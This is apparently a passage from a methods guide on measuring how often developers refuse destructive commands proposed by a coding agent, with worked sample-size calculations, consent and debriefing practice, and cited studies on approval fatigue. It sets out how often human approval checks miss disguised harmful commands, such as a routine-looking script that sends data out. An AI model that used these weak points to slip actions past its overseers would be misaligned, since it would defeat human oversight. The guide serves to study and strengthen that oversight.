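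Catching the failure can also cause trouble, because an alarmed overseer might shut down the agent, cancel passwords or wake the security team at night. Someone who knows about the test must be on call to end it within minutes. The researchers should also avoid testing when a distraction could hurt somebody, such as during a system outage, even though the results then won't cover the times when overseers are busiest.

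Researchers should explain that the request was staged as soon as the overseer has decided. Otherwise, someone who approved the deletion of a customer database might believe until the end of the study that it was really deleted, and someone who refused might distrust the agent for no good reason. Overseers who have been told may tell colleagues who haven't yet been tested. To limit this, researchers can ask them not to, as Victor and colleagues asked their drivers, and can test a whole team within a day or two.

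The lasting risk is that overseers will mistake a real failure for another test. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, 0.2% of them for harmful commands, meets about four harmful commands a month. Planting one more each month would make about a fifth of the harmful commands that developer sees tests, and planting one a week would make half of them tests. Tests should therefore be rare, and overseers should treat every suspicious prompt as real. The deployer can check whether the tests do harm by comparing false alarms and time spent per prompt before and after them. It should never punish a miss, and it should tell overseers the group's result and what will change because of it. If the only change is a reminder to be more careful, overseers have good reason to refuse further tests.

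## A complete study worked through with numbers

Planting failures in live work takes months of preparation, so a company may prefer to start with a controlled study. Suppose a software company has 900 developers who use a coding agent, and it wants to know how often they would stop a destructive command, one that deletes or overwrites something nobody meant to lose. One in 500 of the commands the agent asks to run is destructive, and a typical developer answers 200 approval prompts a week, or 40 per working day. These figures are invented, but 40 a day is at the low end of the "dozens or hundreds" of daily security decisions that Anthropic says developers have to make when answering its prompts.

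The company first writes the sentence it wants to publish, leaving the number blank: "Of our developers who have used the agent for at least 12 weeks, __% refuse a destructive command when one appears in a day's work on a copy of their own project." This is an absolute claim about the company's own staff, and it determines most of the study's design.

- Participants: the company draws names at random from its 900 developers, because volunteers may be more careful than the rest.
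- Prior use: it invites only people who have used the agent regularly for at least 12 weeks, because habits of approving prompts take weeks to form.
- Failure rate: each participant answers 40 prompts in one working day and meets a single destructive command at a random point after the tenth, because an earlier failure in the study would put them on their guard.
- Briefing: participants have had the company's usual security training and hear that the study is about how developers work with the agent, because a warning about planted commands would make them look for one.
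- Stakes: they keep whatever they finish and have their usual deadlines, because they then have something to lose both by approving a deletion and by checking for too long.
- Measures: the researchers record whether each participant refuses the destructive command, how many harmless commands they refuse and how long they spend on each prompt, because a catch rate means little without the false alarms.

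A reputation for careful code review seems to be a poor guide to who reads the prompts, so asking team leaders for careful people may not help the company find them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who weren't. These findings are self-reported.

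After 12 weeks, a developer has answered about 2,400 prompts, roughly five of them for destructive commands. Most participants will therefore already have seen a destructive command, even though the planted one is the first in the study. The researchers should also check participants' settings, even if company policy requires manual approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

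The study needs more than one destructive command, because some are much easier to spot than others. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. But 64.7% of players approved "npm run analyze", a routine-looking command that would have sent data to an outside server, even though the log just above the prompt showed what it would do.

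The company therefore takes eight commands from its own incident records and assigns one at random to each of the 196 participants, so about 25 people see each one. If four of 25 refuse a command, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 6% to 35%. The company can therefore report an average over the eight commands but can't rank them.

### Why the company has to plant the command

If one prompt in 500 contains a destructive command and a developer sees 200 prompts a week, the developer will meet a natural case every two and a half weeks on average. A day of 40 prompts has only about an 8% chance of including one. If 196 developers took part for a day each, they would meet about 16 natural cases in total. Collecting 196 cases this way would take 2,450 developer-days.

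The company could instead follow the 196 developers for two and a half weeks. They would encounter about 196 destructive commands, but 37% of them would encounter none and 26% would encounter two or more. Somebody would have to find the destructive commands among 98,000 prompts, and every one that a developer approved would do real damage.

### How many people the study needs

With one planted command per person, the number of people needed to estimate a catch rate at 95% confidence is roughly

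*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the margin of error. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so 15% is a reasonable guess. For a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or 196 people. Halving the margin would take four times as many. If the guess is badly wrong and the true rate is 50%, 196 people still give a margin of seven points.

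The company needs 196 usable results, so it has to start with more people. For one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers used simulations based on pilot data to estimate how many participants they needed, and aimed for 400 after exclusions. Of the 486 students who finished, they excluded 31 for failing attention checks, 17 for consulting outside sources and 17 for answering too fast. They report 420 remaining, although the subtraction gives 421. With similar losses, the company would need about 227 participants. If half of the developers it invites agree to take part, it has to invite about 454.

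A comparison needs a larger sample. Suppose the company hopes a new approval prompt will raise the catch rate from 15% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 250 people per group, or 500 in total, which is more than half of its developers. If it split the 196 into two groups of 98, the chance would be about 42%, so the study would probably miss an improvement of that size.

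The calculation changes again if the company wants to show that its developers hardly ever miss a destructive command. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance that 59 people all catch the command would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. So if 59 people take part and none misses it, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication estimate its highest plausible risk as about three divided by the number of patients. Here, that shortcut gives 60 people instead of 59. A stricter version on a University of York statistics page leaves a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, so the company would need 72 people.

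A perfect record is hard to achieve even for excellent developers. If they missed only 2% of destructive commands, a group of 59 developers would have no misses just 30% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number needed from 59 to 93. The company has to choose between these tests beforehand. Otherwise, it could keep testing new groups of 59 until one happened to have no misses.

Published results differ just as much in precision. The catch rate in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, based on 36 first-round results, has an interval from about 16% to 44%. The interval for Anthropic's 1,053 testers is about 12% to 16%.

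These intervals allow only for chance. The browser game recorded more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players caught 66.3% of threats on average, and if every play came from a different person, chance would shift this figure by half a percentage point at most. Even with this much data, the rate at work could be far from 66.3%, because about 34% of the game's commands were threats and players had been warned about them.

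Players, who had been warned to expect dangerous commands, caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's testers, who had no such warning, refused 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands they met. The people, the commands and the time pressure also differed, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Adding more players would have made the 88% more precise, but it would not have brought the figure closer to the rate at which people catch such commands at work.

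### Several commands per person

The company could also plant ten destructive commands for each of 20 people and get 200 results from a tenth of the participants, but one person's results tend to resemble each other. If they correlate at 0.3 (an invented figure), 200 results give only as much precision as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent ones. Matching the precision of 196 people with one command each would take only 73 people with ten each.

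But testing those 73 people would instead measure how many destructive commands developers stop once they have learned to look for them. This can be good enough for choosing between designs. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around their combined consequences, so comparing them tests only the effect of the arrangement.

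With 20 volunteers per interface, though, the comparison can detect only large differences. If each person's decisions again correlate at 0.3, the 240 decisions per interface provide about as much information as 56 independent ones, which is barely enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75%. The catch rates are based on even fewer decisions, because some of the requests were legitimate.

### A cheap version and a full one

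Suppose the company's budget allows either an afternoon with crowd workers or the full study. The invented costs are £15 an hour for a crowd worker and £300 a day for a developer.

| | Cheap version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 crowd workers who pass a short test on shell commands | 227 of the company's developers, for 196 usable results |
| Prior use of the agent | A ten-minute tutorial | At least 12 weeks |
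| Session | Two hours | One working day |
| Destructive commands | 6 among 60 prompts | 1 among 40 prompts |
| Briefing | Approve or refuse each command | A study of how developers work with the agent |
| Stakes | A fee and a small bonus | Own project (in a copy) and usual deadlines |
| Prompt designs | Two, with 50 people each | The one in use |
| Cost | £3,000 | About £68,000, less the value of the work finished |

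The cheap version supports a relative claim, such as "newcomers who were looking for destructive commands stopped more of them with the new prompt than with the old one". Assuming the same correlation as before, it could detect a rise from about 60% to 77%. It doesn't show what share of destructive commands the company's developers would stop, or whether the new prompt still helps after three months of daily use.

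The full version supports the absolute claim the company wrote at the start. It can't show whether another prompt would work better, because it tests only one. It also reveals almost nothing about any individual developer, since someone who approves one destructive command might have refused the next. A company that can afford both versions should run the cheap one first. It can then drop a prompt that confuses people, replace commands that everybody or nobody catches, and spend the larger sum testing the design it plans to use.

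Even the cheap version can become expensive if the company advertises it openly. Wu and colleagues kept 124 of the 492 submissions they received through social media and referrals. Most of the rest were completed implausibly fast, and others were duplicates or failed an attention check. They kept 79 of the 91 submissions from Prolific, where they had filtered for people who work in software. They also warn that AI agents can pass attention checks, and one answer they excluded began "A strong survey response would be:".

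### The plan to register and the purpose to withhold

Preregistration means filing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they prefer. In this study, the choice of analysis could change the result almost as much as chance does. Suppose 30 of the 196 developers refuse the destructive command, a catch rate of 15%. Twelve developers, nine of whom refused, say afterwards that they suspected a test. Leaving out those twelve lowers the catch rate to 21 of 184, or 11%. A security team that wants a budget for automated checks might prefer the lower figure, and a manager who wants to keep the prompts might prefer the higher one.

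The plan should therefore state which figure is the main result and that the company will publish both. It should also define what counts as a refusal. A developer who asks the agent to explain the command and then rejects it has caught it, but the plan needs a rule for a developer who has not answered by the end of the day. It also has to name the sample size, the grounds for exclusion and the trial that counts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* preregistered hypotheses only about the final trials. Its statistical model also allowed for some questions being harder than others, and the company's analysis needs a similar allowance for its eight commands.

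A curious developer could learn the study's purpose from a publicly registered plan. To prevent this, researchers can use a registry that keeps the plan private until a date they choose.

Participants must know enough to decide whether to take part, but they needn't know which behaviour the researchers will count. The consent screen in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a useful model of what to tell them. It described a study of collaboration with an AI assistant, gave the length as about 15 minutes, and said that the researchers would record responses without names and that participants could stop at any time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent browsing websites with manipulative designs, and the researchers did not tell them that the study was about those designs because they wanted natural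 behaviour.

The company shouldn't copy everything from the permission study. Participants in that study also read that they should answer carefully and that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". These instructions do little harm when researchers compare groups that all read the same text. In a study meant to produce an absolute claim, they could make people more watchful than usual.

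The company's consent form should be true, even if it is incomplete. It can say that the study is about working with the agent, that the researchers will log every prompt and answer, and that they will explain some details only at the end. Participants should be able to withdraw their data after that explanation. The company has to report how many do, because people who approved the destructive command have more reason to withdraw. If 16 of them withdrew, the catch rate would rise from 30 of 196 (15%) to 30 of 180 (17%).

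### Signs that the study has failed

Some failures show up in the data, provided the researchers look for them before they settle on a result.

Participants may guess the study's purpose. If 60 of the 196 mention dangerous commands when the researchers ask what the study was about, the catch rate comes from a group in which some people were watching for such commands. Excluding those 60 won't fix this, because some people realise the purpose only when the destructive command appears.

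Colleagues who have taken part may warn those who have not. To check for this, the company can assign people to test days at random and compare the first days with the last. If 6 of the first 49 participants refuse the command and 15 of the last 49 do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier results may still be usable, but there will be too few to give the planned precision.

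In a study with several failures per person, participants may catch the later ones far more often than the first, which suggests that they learned during the study to look for failures. The company's full version can't reveal this pattern, because no participant sees more than one planted command.

It is also a bad sign if nobody raises a false alarm. The 196 developers answer 7,644 harmless prompts between them. Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary work, and at that rate roughly 30% of participants would refuse none of their 39 harmless commands, so something is wrong if all 196 refuse none. They may be clicking through to finish early, or may not have found the refuse button. The harmless commands may also be so obviously harmless that the destructive one stands out.

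Too many false alarms suggest that participants are blocking commands out of suspicion. In the browser game, players blocked one safe command, which only deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. If the company's participants behaved similarly, a high catch rate would not show that they could tell threats from safe commands.

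### Wording the result

If none of this happens, the company can fill in the blank. A fair statement of the result might read:

> Thirty of 196 developers (15%; 95% interval 11% to 21%) refused a destructive command when one appeared among 40 approval prompts in a day's work on a copy of their own project. Among those who did not suspect a test, 11% refused. Participants refused 2% of harmless commands. We invited a random sample of our developers who had used the agent for at least 12 weeks, and half took part. They knew they were in a study, and nothing they approved could do real damage. About one command in 500 is destructive in normal use, compared with one in 40 here. The result covers eight kinds of command and the current version of the agent.

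An overstated version of the same result is easier to remember:

> Developers miss 85% of dangerous AI actions, so human approval doesn't work.

The overstated version is pessimistic, but it still goes beyond the evidence. It generalizes from one company's result to all developers, and from eight kinds of command to every dangerous thing an AI system might do. It presents the 85% miss rate as exact, although the study's interval runs from 79% to 89%. The conclusion that approval doesn't work requires information the study didn't collect, such as how much damage the refused commands would have done, how long the prompts take to answer and whether another check would have stopped the same commands.

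Readers may drop the conditions even if the company states them. Three days after Anthropic published its experiment, the creator of the scalex.dev game wrote that the experiment "confirms" that asking users to approve everything causes fatigue, although the decline in Anthropic's data has other possible explanations. The company can make this less likely by putting the most important conditions in the same sentence as the percentage.
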